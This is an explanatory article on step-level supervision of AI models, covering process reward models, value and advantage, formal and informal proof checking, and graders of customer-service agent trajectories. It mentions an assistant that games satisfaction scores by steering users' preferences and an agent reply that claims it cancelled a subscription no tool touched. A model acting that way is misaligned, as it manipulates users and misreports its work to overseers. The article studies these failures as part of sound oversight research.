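# Step-level supervision: steps that can be judged on inspection and steps whose quality depends on what follows

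## Supervising a model step by step

Step-level supervision is a way of training and checking AI models in which a grader scores the individual steps of a model's work, not only the final result. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. Early experiments used school mathematics, where a model writes out its working line by line. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists later applications in code, robotics and agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by searching the web or changing a database.

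The steps in these applications can differ greatly. A step might be a model writing 3x = 15 after 3x + 6 = 21. Or a customer might ask an airline's AI agent for a different flight, and the agent's step is to cancel the existing booking before looking for a new one.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can judge the first step on inspection, because the new line follows from the old one and nothing the model writes afterwards will change that. A grader can also judge some aspects of the cancellation on inspection. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it updates the booking database, and the transcript shows whether it did. Whether it was wise to cancel first depends on whether the other flight has a seat, which nobody has checked yet. If there is a seat, the order of the two actions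 did no harm, but otherwise the customer now has no flight at all. In one *GRADUS* (2026) task, the agent cancels a trip, the customer then asks for a replacement, and the flight they want turns out to be short of seats. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) found that failures in airline tasks concentrate on changes to reservations, including cancelling and rebooking.

### The basic terms

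A *step* is one unit of a model's work that receives its own grade: a line of reasoning, a tool call or a dialogue turn. The *prefix* is everything before the step, including the problem or the customer's request. The *continuation* is everything after it, including the model's later steps and responses from outside the model. The continuation of the line of algebra is only more of the model's writing, while the continuation of the cancellation also includes the seat count on another flight, which the agent doesn't control.

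*Outcome supervision* grades only the final result. In the formal definition in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), the learner sees the full record of every step, plus the final result, but gets no label for any step. Step-level supervision, which researchers usually call process supervision, adds those labels. In the same definition, each step is labeled 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.

People can't grade every step a model takes, so developers train a second model, called a *process reward model* (PRM), on a sample of graded steps so that it can score individual steps. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final results instead. Developers use both kinds of model to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

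Sources differ on what a PRM's score measures. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a step label records whether the step is valid given the preceding steps. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), by Li, Huang and colleagues, the score is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given everything so far. They note that some earlier PRMs look for local errors and others estimate eventual success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a PRM as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", which includes both meanings without distinguishing them. The distinction can often be ignored for a line of algebra, but not for the cancellation, where the agent may have followed every rule and still left the customer stranded.

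### Value and advantage

The "useful" half has an exact form, which comes from reinforcement learning. Score the final result $R$ as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Write $s$ for the prefix, $a$ for the step, and $\pi$ for the policy, meaning the rule by which the model picks its next steps. The *value* of a point in the work is the expected final result from there, under a stated way of continuing. There is a value just before the step and a value just after it:

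$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ \text{then follow } \pi]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then follow } \pi]$$

The *advantage* of a step is the second minus the first:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose a model is halfway through a word problem and has two possible next steps. With probability 0.25 it sets up an equation, and from there it reaches the right answer 80% of the time. With probability 0.75 it starts guessing numbers, and from there it reaches the right answer 40% of the time. The value before the step is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Setting up the equation therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and guessing has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Guessing still leads to the right answer 40% of the time, so a successful solution can contain a step with a negative advantage.

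Advantage subtracts the value of the position a step starts from, so the step gets no credit for progress made before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with an example of two half-finished solutions, one more promising than the other. A step in the promising one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step in the other raises it by 0.20. A search procedure that ranks steps by $Q$ alone keeps the harmful step because it started from a better position.

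The advantage still depends on $\pi$. If a solver is strong enough to finish the word problem correctly from either step, every value becomes 1 and both advantages become 0. Setlur and colleagues find in practice that an overly capable solver can't be used to distinguish good steps from bad ones, since it recovers from all of them. So a claim that a step has a value of 0.8 is incomplete unless it specifies who or what finishes the solution.

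Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) apply the same formulas to agents in *AgentPRM* because, they argue, actions in agent tasks have no clear-cut correctness to grade. In their example, an agent has to leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there, so a necessary step looks like a move away from the goal.

We can't observe a prefix's value directly. In the usual method of estimating it, as Li and colleagues describe it, a model finishes the work $N$ times from the same prefix, and the estimate is $K/N$, where $K$ is the number of successes. Their training data used 16 continuations per prefix. If the true value is 0.5, the number of successes out of 16 has a standard deviation of 2, so 6 and 10 are both unremarkable, and a PRM trained to match the raw ratio learns a good deal of noise. For a maths problem, running more continuations reduces the noise. An agent that has cancelled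 a real booking can't repeat the cancellation 16 times, so estimating the value requires a simulator or a forecast.

### Where the idea came from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early version in 2014, which he called approval-directed agents. A goal-directed agent picks whatever action best serves its goal. Christiano's agent instead estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. He expected this design to fail more gently, because a lazy overseer would lead to lacklustre work, while a slightly wrong goal would lead the system to work against its users.

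He acknowledged that an agent playing chess should make good moves, whereas an approval-directed agent makes moves the overseer thinks are good, so its play is limited by the weaker of the agent and the overseer. He also told the overseer to rate actions higher when their expected consequences were better, so approval included a forecast from the start.

In one of his examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. These ratings reflect which action is best but not how bad a collapse would be.

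Eight years later, DeepMind ran the first thorough experiment. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they showed a model a few worked examples and then reinforced whichever solutions ended in the right number. For process supervision, they trained the same base model to imitate full solutions written by people. In both cases they drew 96 attempts per problem and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

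| Training | How the team selected an attempt | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar final answers, but the outcome-trained model more often reached them by bad reasoning. The paper's headline figure, a fall in reasoning errors among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%, is not a like-for-like comparison. The 14.0% is for the best earlier system, a different and larger model, and the 3.4% is from the last row of the table, which mixes both kinds of supervision. The rows above it give the like-for-like comparisons, but those numbers are also rough, because the annotators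 read 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts only errors both annotators marked, and 31.7%, which counts errors either one marked. The gap is in the same direction in both comparisons, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size.

The annotators were catching errors such as a line stating that there are two days in a day, which one faulty solution used to reach the right answer, 12 face masks. A reader can tell that this line is wrong without reading the steps that follow.

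Annotators were told to mark the first step with a "major mistake", meaning that the step either stated something incorrect or would have to be undone for the model to reach the right solution. They could check whether a step was incorrect from the step itself and what came before it, but whether it had to be undone depended on what could still follow. When the problem is easy and there is a reference solution, an annotator can apply both tests without noticing the switch between them.

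Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that their ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, although it had learned only from final answers. The labels it was trained on agreed on only 77%. They suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere. For example, an assistant may earn better satisfaction scores by manipulating its users.

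OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) later compared reward models on harder maths problems, using human step labels that it released as PRM800K. The process-supervised model was also better at picking solutions with correct final answers, though OpenAI said it was unknown how far this would extend beyond maths. Models still reach right answers through unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models gave correct answers to 117 of 146 olympiad-level problems, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers. *FAPO* (2025) found that such lucky solutions persist throughout outcome-reward training and even speed it up early on, because they offer a shortcut to reward.

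### The case for supervising process

Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published a general argument for this approach, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), seven months before the DeepMind paper. It credits most of the ideas to Christiano and Uesato and gives two reasons for the approach.

The first is that outcomes may be unavailable. Ought wants AI to help with long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, and it describes collecting outcome data for tasks like these as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". A developer can't wait thirty years to find out whether to reward a thirty-year forecast. If people can judge the reasoning instead, training can go ahead now.

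The second is that a system can game outcome measures. Any measure only approximates what people want, and corrupting the measurement may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the job. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximise total user satisfaction, which might steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users grade each action separately, and later changes in their preferences don't affect the grade, steering them doesn't improve the assistant's grades. The assistant could still steer them by accident, but training wouldn't encourage it.

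Both reasons seem sound to the extent that the grader can tell a good step from a bad one without knowing the outcome. Ought's choice of tasks is awkward here, because the worth of a step in them may show only later. A mathematician can check the proof of a lemma today but may not learn for a decade, if ever, whether the lemma was worth a year's work. Similarly, a grader can check a forecaster's arithmetic, but the choice of which past cases to reason from may look sensible to everyone and still turn out badly.

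Ought recognises part of the difficulty. It calls breaking long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones the fundamental problem in building such systems, and its sketch of a literature review shows that some of these pieces are easier to judge than others. A reader can check whether a study is a randomised trial by looking at the study, but whether the search terms were good depends on what the search finds and misses. Ought also describes a process-based business adviser that imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in foresight, and an outcome-based version that learns from decisions that look good in hindsight. The line of algebra gets the same grade in foresight and hindsight, but the cancelled booking may not, and a grader's good-faith approval of it shows only that the step looked reasonable at the time. This leaves open when approving each step amounts to approving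 good work.

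## Steps that can be judged correct on inspection

A grader who approves the line of algebra will have no reason to change the grade later, and we can say exactly why. Write $x$ for the prefix (the value formulas called it $s$), $a$ for the step and $z$ for the continuation. Let $P(x,a,z)$ be a property that the step either has or lacks, such as "this line follows from the earlier ones" or "this action left the customer with a flight". The property is *locally verifiable* if its verdict is the same for every possible continuation,

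$$P(x,a,z) = P(x,a,z') \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

and if there is an available checker $C$, a person or a program, that can work out the verdict from the prefix and the step alone:

$$C(x,a) = P(x,a,z).$$

The definition applies to a property of a step, not to the step as a whole. For the same cancellation, "the customer said yes before the agent cancelled" is locally verifiable, but "cancelling was wise" isn't.

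For a verdict on a step to hold regardless of what comes later, the grader must fix the standard in advance and the evidence must already exist.

Suppose a student writes "clearly, n² is even" and the teacher hasn't decided how much detail she wants. If the solution ends well, she accepts the line, and if it ends badly, she marks it down for lack of proof. The same line's grade depends on what follows because she chose her standard after reading the rest of the solution.

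If an airline agent tells a customer, without having searched, that the evening flight has three seats left, the claim is already true or false, but a grader can't tell which from the prefix. If the agent searches first, the prefix includes the search result, and the grader can check the claim against it.

Suppose the search has found one seat, and the agent cancels the old booking to take it. Another traveller buys the seat a second later. The grader had all the evidence there was and a clear standard, which was whether the customer ends up with a flight. Approving the cancellation was still a mistake by that standard.

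Judging a step on inspection also requires a checker that can tell whether the step is correct. Suppose a proof contains the line "the Riemann hypothesis is true", referring to a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Later steps don't affect whether the line is true, but no available checker can tell whether it is. A grader can tell whether the proof has established the line at that point, which is different from whether the line is true and is what graders of proofs usually want to know.

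### Formal proofs

The clearest case is a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every part obeys fixed rules. Lean tracks a proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *FaithSieve*, 2026). Each step turns one state into the next, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

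Take the fact 3n + 6 = 21 and the goal n = 5. In simplified form, a derivation might run:

1. 3n + 6 − 6 = 21 − 6, subtracting the same number from both sides.
2. 3n = 15, by arithmetic.
3. n = 5, dividing both sides by the same number, which must not be zero.

For line 1, the checker subtracts 6 from each side of the given equation and compares the result with the line. For line 2, it simplifies both sides of line 1. For line 3, it divides by 3 and confirms that 3 isn't zero. Line 3 matches the goal, so the proof is complete.

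The rules were fixed before the derivation began, and each check uses only earlier lines. Line 2 would still pass if we deleted line 3 or replaced it with nonsense. The checker would also pass 3n + 7 = 22, which is valid but doesn't help us find n.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why formal proofs are easy to check. Every statement has a single precise meaning, and the proof is divided into self-contained parts with explicit premises and conclusions. The checker can take the earlier parts as given and check only whether each part's premises imply its conclusion.

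Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. Checking a step of an ordinary proof with Lean requires translating it first, and if the translation drops an assumption or reverses an implication, Lean may prove a different statement. A translation can also combine steps. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a direct proof that *a* implies *c* doesn't show that either step was sound. If a search for a Lean proof runs out of time, the step may still be correct, so Wang and colleagues record the result as inconclusive.

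### What informal mathematics adds

Mathematicians rarely write at the level of detail that Lean requires, so a grader needs rules for what an author may leave out. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired experts to grade AI-written olympiad proofs step by step, and published the grading instructions. If an author writes that Case 2 follows by an argument similar to Case 1, the grader must check that Case 2 meets the assumptions the argument needs and that the same reasoning applies. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which is stricter about the word "trivial", lets a proof skip a step that needs little reasoning, but tells its model grader to assume that the author couldn't derive a skipped step that isn't immediately obvious.

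Both rules can be applied using only what is written, but a capable reader may fill a gap without noticing it. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found model graders inventing a missing justification and then passing the proof. In one prompt, they use this habit by instructing the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

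A missing case is harder to assign to a particular step. If a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero, every line before the conclusion may be true. *Hard2Verify* therefore instructs graders to mark the final step as incorrect or, if the gap is in an intermediate result, the step that states that result.

Some proofs use a lemma before proving it. The lines before such a step don't support it, and whether the finished proof does depends on what follows. Naik and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why models given a strict step-by-step prompt rejected correct proofs, since the structure of the whole proof can resolve an apparent inconsistency in one place. With this prompt, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones) fell by 27.3%.

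Proofs also cite results from elsewhere. The grader has to check that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the proof states and applies its conclusion correctly. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gives a formula for the support a step needs:

$$\Gamma \cup \Sigma \vdash_{T} a$$

Here $\Gamma$ is what the proof itself has supplied, $\Sigma$ is the outside results it uses, and $T$ is background such as basic logic and routine rewriting. The formula means that $\Gamma$ and $\Sigma$ together imply the step's conclusion $a$, given $T$. A published theorem doesn't depend on how the proof continues, so a grader who can look the theorem up can judge the step without seeing later ones.

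The grader also needs a rule for sound steps that build on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a solution that states 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. They count the second step as incorrect, although 3 + 5 is 8. Under the grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), valid reasoning from a wrong result isn't an error. With either rule, the grader needs only the prefix and the step to reach a verdict. The first error is also the same under both rules, because they differ only on steps that follow a mistake. The number of wrong steps can differ, so a count means little unless we know which rule the graders used.

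### Local is not the same as easy

The statement "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" is false, and no later step in a solution can change that. Someone with only pencil and paper could spend years looking for a factor. If we tell her to try 193,707,721, she can do the division in a few minutes. She had all the information she needed before the hint, but using it would have taken far more work.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared asking a model whether a whole research proof was valid with asking the same model whether one proposed error was real. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.68 on the first task and 0.90 on the second. Guessing would score 0.5.

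*Hard2Verify* shows how much work it can take to judge a step on inspection. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, could consult the official solutions and use software. Grading one solution still took 90 minutes on average, followed by three rounds of review, and the whole project took more than 500 hours.

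The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect, though under the rule about inherited mistakes a single slip can account for several of the 780. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as graders. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | First error found in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.5% |
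| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 1.3% |

The weaker models failed mainly by approving almost everything, so a high figure in the first column is no evidence of skill. The Qwen model, a PRM, scored 37.3 here, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems. More reasoning per attempt helped some graders a good deal, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by a smaller model made almost no difference.

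### How well newer models find the first error

These are 2025 models, and their successors do better. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on the same solutions eight times and rejected a step if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the incorrect steps but also raised more false alarms.

Finding the first error in a solution is harder than noticing that the solution is flawed. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three grading errors: passing a flawed solution, rejecting a sound one, and noticing that a solution is flawed but blaming the wrong step. Wang and colleagues tested six models on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory. GPT-5.4, the best of the six, correctly judged whether a proof was sound 88.3% of the time. It correctly cleared a sound proof or identified the first wrong step in a flawed one 72.3% of the time. On this second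 measure, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two points of GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 48.0%.

The team then had GPT-5.4 break the proofs into smaller steps and try to settle doubtful ones in Lean, using only translations that a separate check had found faithful. Exact accuracy rose to 81.4%. When they loosened the check on translations, accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly worse than the model alone. All these figures may be too high, because an older model, GPT-4o, wrote the proofs, and Pandit and colleagues found that graders catch a weaker model's mistakes more easily.

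A grader can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% on judging proofs but 74% when it also had to explain in detail why the correct ones worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 93%.

Performance drops again on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The papers contained 109 known errors, and GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of them after eight runs. On a smaller set of AI-written research proofs, the stronger GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors that expert referees had identified. Splitting each proof into parts with explicit premises and checking them one at a time raised the share to 66%.

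### Strict checking of research proofs

Sun tested a more demanding procedure on 11 valid and 10 flawed proofs from First Proof, a set of problems that mathematicians came across in their own research. An AI agent splits each proof into steps and writes each step out in more detail, listing everything it relies on. The agent marks a step as verified only if every outside result the step uses has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a specific fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and then re-examine it. The agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects the proof after five rounds without progress.

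The agent rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The same underlying model, reading sentence by sentence without the rules about sources, rejected 9 flawed proofs and accepted 9 valid ones. Both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, compared with an average of 16 for GPT-5.4 judging each proof as a whole. The only evidence that the extra rules help beyond close reading is therefore the one additional flawed proof that the agent rejected. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply told to look for flaws and non-trivial gaps, and suspects that it had seen the material in training.

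The three valid proofs that the agent rejected are more informative. In one, specialists assume that a certain group consists of matrices, which the general definition doesn't guarantee. In the other two, the problem's stated conditions allowed zeros on a matrix's diagonal, but experts assume that the entries are positive. In all three, the agent applied the written definitions without the experts' unwritten conventions. Sun reports that the agent accepted the first proof once it had the problem's initial conditions and a reference solution. An expert who knows the convention can judge such a step on inspection, but a checker can't do so unless it has been given the convention.

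### Formats, permissions and policies

Much of an agent's work is also open to this kind of checking. When an agent calls a tool, it fills in named fields, such as an order number and an amount, and a program can inspect them before the call runs. The reliability of this check depends on what the program inspects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checkers on 500 incorrect tool calls. A checker that looked only at the field names accepted 437 of them, because a call can have the right field names and still be wrong. Adding checks on the tool, the values, and extra or duplicate fields reduced this to 62, and requiring an exact match reduced it to zero.

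*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk to test how well models check an agent's conduct. The desk's written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility before paying a refund. The refund must be exactly the authorised amount, and the final reply may state only what the tools' outputs support. A grader can check each of these requirements against the record up to that step, including whether the order belongs to the customer who is asking. The refund tool doesn't enforce the procedure and will pay out even if the agent never checked eligibility.

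A scripted agent that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by changing one thing in a clean run. Four of the faults left the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model judged every run twice, once seeing only the request and the reply, and once seeing all the steps with an instruction to check each one. The table gives the rate at which it flagged faulty runs minus the rate at which it flagged the clean runs they came from, so 0 means it flagged both equally often and 1 means it flagged every faulty run and no clean ones.

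| Fault | Reply changed? | Judge sees only the reply | Judge checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stopped too early | Yes | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0.16 | 0.18 |

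The zeros follow from the design, since the reply-only judge read identical text in both runs. In those four rows, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs and flagged the clean originals just as often, so its rate on the faulty runs alone would wrongly suggest partial success. The judge that checked each step flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

The two judges received different instructions and saw different material, so Mohammadi also showed the model every step while asking only about the reply. The model then scored 0.69 on the four faults that left the reply unchanged. Seeing the steps was necessary to catch these faults, and the instruction to check each step accounted for the rest of the difference.

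A program with eight rules did as well as the step-checking judge on three of those four faults and also caught every early stop. It missed all the unnecessary order lookups and invented promises because none of its rules covered them.

These faults were planted, and a model's own faults can look different. When the same 14-billion-parameter model ran the support desk for 60 cases, the rules and an outcome check flagged 13, all for stopping too early. In a later run of the step-checking prompt, the judge flagged only 6 of those 13. Most of the 7 it missed ended in a reply that read like a proper resolution.

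The invented promises also show that a step that can be judged on inspection can still be hard to judge. The judge had the tools' outputs and only needed to compare them with the reply. Of the four invented sentences, it flagged an apology offering a voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, although no tool output mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

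## Correct steps and useful steps in mathematics

A solution can be correct on every line and still make no progress toward the answer. From 3n + 6 = 21, a model could write 3n + 7 = 22, then 3n + 8 = 23, and continue indefinitely without making a mistake or getting closer to finding n. Mathematics is the standard example of work that people can check on inspection. Inspection can show that a line is valid, but whether the line is useful is a separate question, even in school algebra.

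### Neutral and positive steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset released by OpenAI in which people judged steps for both correctness and usefulness. Labellers marked each step of a model's solution as positive, neutral or negative. The instructions in the paper's appendix define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with any calculations easy to verify. A positive step meets these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. By these rules, 3n + 7 = 22 is neutral and 3n = 15 is positive.

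The paper's main text describes the neutral label slightly differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Under either description, a valid step that doesn't help can be labeled neutral.

Labellers knew the final answer to each problem but had no worked solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one approach. They had to decide for themselves whether a step made progress towards the answer. This is easy for a step like 3n = 15, but a labeller who marks "let's try induction" as progress is predicting that induction will help.

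In the first phase of the project, the labels also determined how each solution continued. The model proposed several next steps, a labeller graded them all, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. If every proposal was negative, the labeller could write a step instead. Lightman and colleagues report that these solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". In other solutions, the model kept producing negative steps and needed constant help. Labellers could grade every neutral step correctly and still end up with a solution that made little progress.

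The team stopped working this way after about 40,000 labels, roughly 5% of the final training set. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labellers graded each one up to its first negative step. The labels no longer affected how a solution continued, so solutions no longer stalled during labelling.

The paper's best-known result came from choosing among finished solutions. A PRM built on GPT-4 and trained on these labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, whose problems are harder than the grade-school ones in GSM8K. It clearly beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. The outcome model had been trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, so the team also compared smaller models trained on identical solutions, for which the large PRM supplied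 the labels in place of humans. The models trained on step labels did better in this comparison too.

To score a whole solution, the team multiplied the PRM's probabilities that each step was good. The best scoring rule they tried counted neutral steps as positive, so it ignored the distinction between correct steps and useful ones. This makes sense for finished solutions, because a correct but useless step hardly matters once the solution has reached its answer. The distinction matters much more while someone still has to choose the next step.

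### A legal step that loses the proof

A line like 3n + 7 = 22 wastes time, but it only adds a fact, so we can still prove anything we could prove before it. Some legal steps do leave us unable to prove something we could prove before, as a very small formal proof shows.

Proofs in Lean often work backwards from the goal. A step replaces the current goal with one or more new goals whose proofs would be enough to prove the old one. Suppose we know q and want to prove "p or q", where p and q are unrelated statements. Proving either one is enough. If we choose to prove q, we are done, because we already know it. If we choose p, Lean accepts the step, because a proof of p would also prove "p or q". But this valid step has replaced a goal we could easily prove with one we can't prove from what we know, since p could be false even when q is true.

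Suppose the goal is "p and q". The natural step is to split it into two goals, p and q. This is safe because if the original goal has a proof, so do both new goals.

Logicians write the two rules like this, with $\Gamma$ for the known facts and $\Gamma \vdash p$ meaning that p is provable from them:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash p}{\Gamma \vdash p \lor q} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma \vdash p \qquad \Gamma \vdash q}{\Gamma \vdash p \land q}$$

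Both rules are sound, meaning that if everything above the line is provable, so is the statement below it. A rule is *invertible* if, whenever the statement below the line is provable, everything above it is provable too. The rule for "and" is invertible, but the rule for "or" isn't, because when $\Gamma$ contains only q, as in our example, the statement below the line is provable and the one above it is not.

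Non-invertible steps are common in ordinary mathematics. To show that a + b is at most 10, someone might try to show that a and b are each at most 5. Those two bounds would imply the original claim, so a grader should accept the logic. But if a is 7 and b is 2, the plan cannot work even though the original claim is true, because a is greater than 5.

Programs that search for proofs have to distinguish correct steps from useful ones. In Aesop, a Lean proof-search tool that Jannis Limperg and Asta Halkjær From presented in 2023, users mark rules as safe or unsafe. A safe rule should turn a provable goal only into provable goals, as splitting "p and q" does. Aesop applies safe rules early and doesn't go back to try alternatives. An unsafe rule, such as choosing one side of "p or q" to prove, is just as valid but might turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, so the user attaches an estimate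 of how likely it is to succeed. Aesop multiplies these estimates along each branch of the search, works on the most promising goal first, and can return to the others if that fails.

Picking p raises three questions. The first is whether the move is legal, which Lean can check from the step alone. The second is whether the new goal has a proof. The answer is already fixed when the prover picks p, since nothing it does later can make p follow from q, but it can be hard to find. For an invertible rule, one general argument covers every goal, and for a short logical formula a truth table is enough. In richer mathematics, no program can decide every case. The third is whether this particular prover will complete the proof, which depends on what it does next, even after a safe step.

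### Steering by correctness

The Game of 24 shows the same problem in plain arithmetic. A player must combine four given numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player might start with 4 − 3 = 1. The arithmetic is right and the move is legal, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can make at most 4.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, used the Game of 24 and the GSM8K word problems to compare ways of scoring unfinished solutions. They labelled each step twice, once for whether it was correct and once for whether it was both correct and helpful. For the Game of 24, a program could produce both labels by listing every solution and checking whether the step belonged to one. For GSM8K, they had GPT-4 sort steps into correct, incorrect and "unnecessary", meaning logically valid but unhelpful.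 An unnecessary step counted as good in the correctness labels and bad in the helpfulness labels.

The two sets of labels agreed on 98.6% of steps in GSM8K and 56.9% in the Game of 24. Both tasks involve little more than arithmetic. In a GSM8K problem, a correct step is nearly always a useful one, so a grader who confuses the two will rarely mislabel a step. In the Game of 24, each move uses up two of the numbers, and many correct moves leave numbers that can't make 24.

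Yu and colleagues trained one scoring model on each set of labels, and a third on final results alone. They called this third model an outcome-supervised value model, or OVM. Each step of a training solution gets the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose ten training solutions begin with the same steps and three of them succeed. For that shared beginning, the model sees three 1s and seven 0s, and has to choose one score $v$ that minimises

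$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (v - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of solution $i$. The best choice is the average, 0.3, which is an estimate of the value of that beginning under the model that wrote the solutions. Nobody has labelled an individual step, and the score has nothing to say about whether each one was correct.

The team then had a small language model, Llama 2 7B, play the game in two ways. In the first, it wrote 20 full solutions and the scoring model picked the best. In the second, it proposed 20 candidates for each step, and the scoring model picked one to continue from.

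| What the scoring model learned from | Picks from 20 finished solutions | Picks one candidate at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of each step | 60.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness and helpfulness | 61.7% | 72.7% |
| Final results only (OVM) | 65.3% | 76.7% |

The correctness model judged finished solutions reasonably well, because a solution wins if every step is correct and the last one makes 24. Halfway through a solution, correctness gave no basis for scoring a winning move above a legal move that led to a dead end. The language model got 8.8% of solutions right without guidance, and slightly fewer when guided by correctness alone. Accuracy fell because the search discarded candidates based on these scores. When the search kept ten candidates at each step, accuracy with the correctness model recovered to 53.3%.

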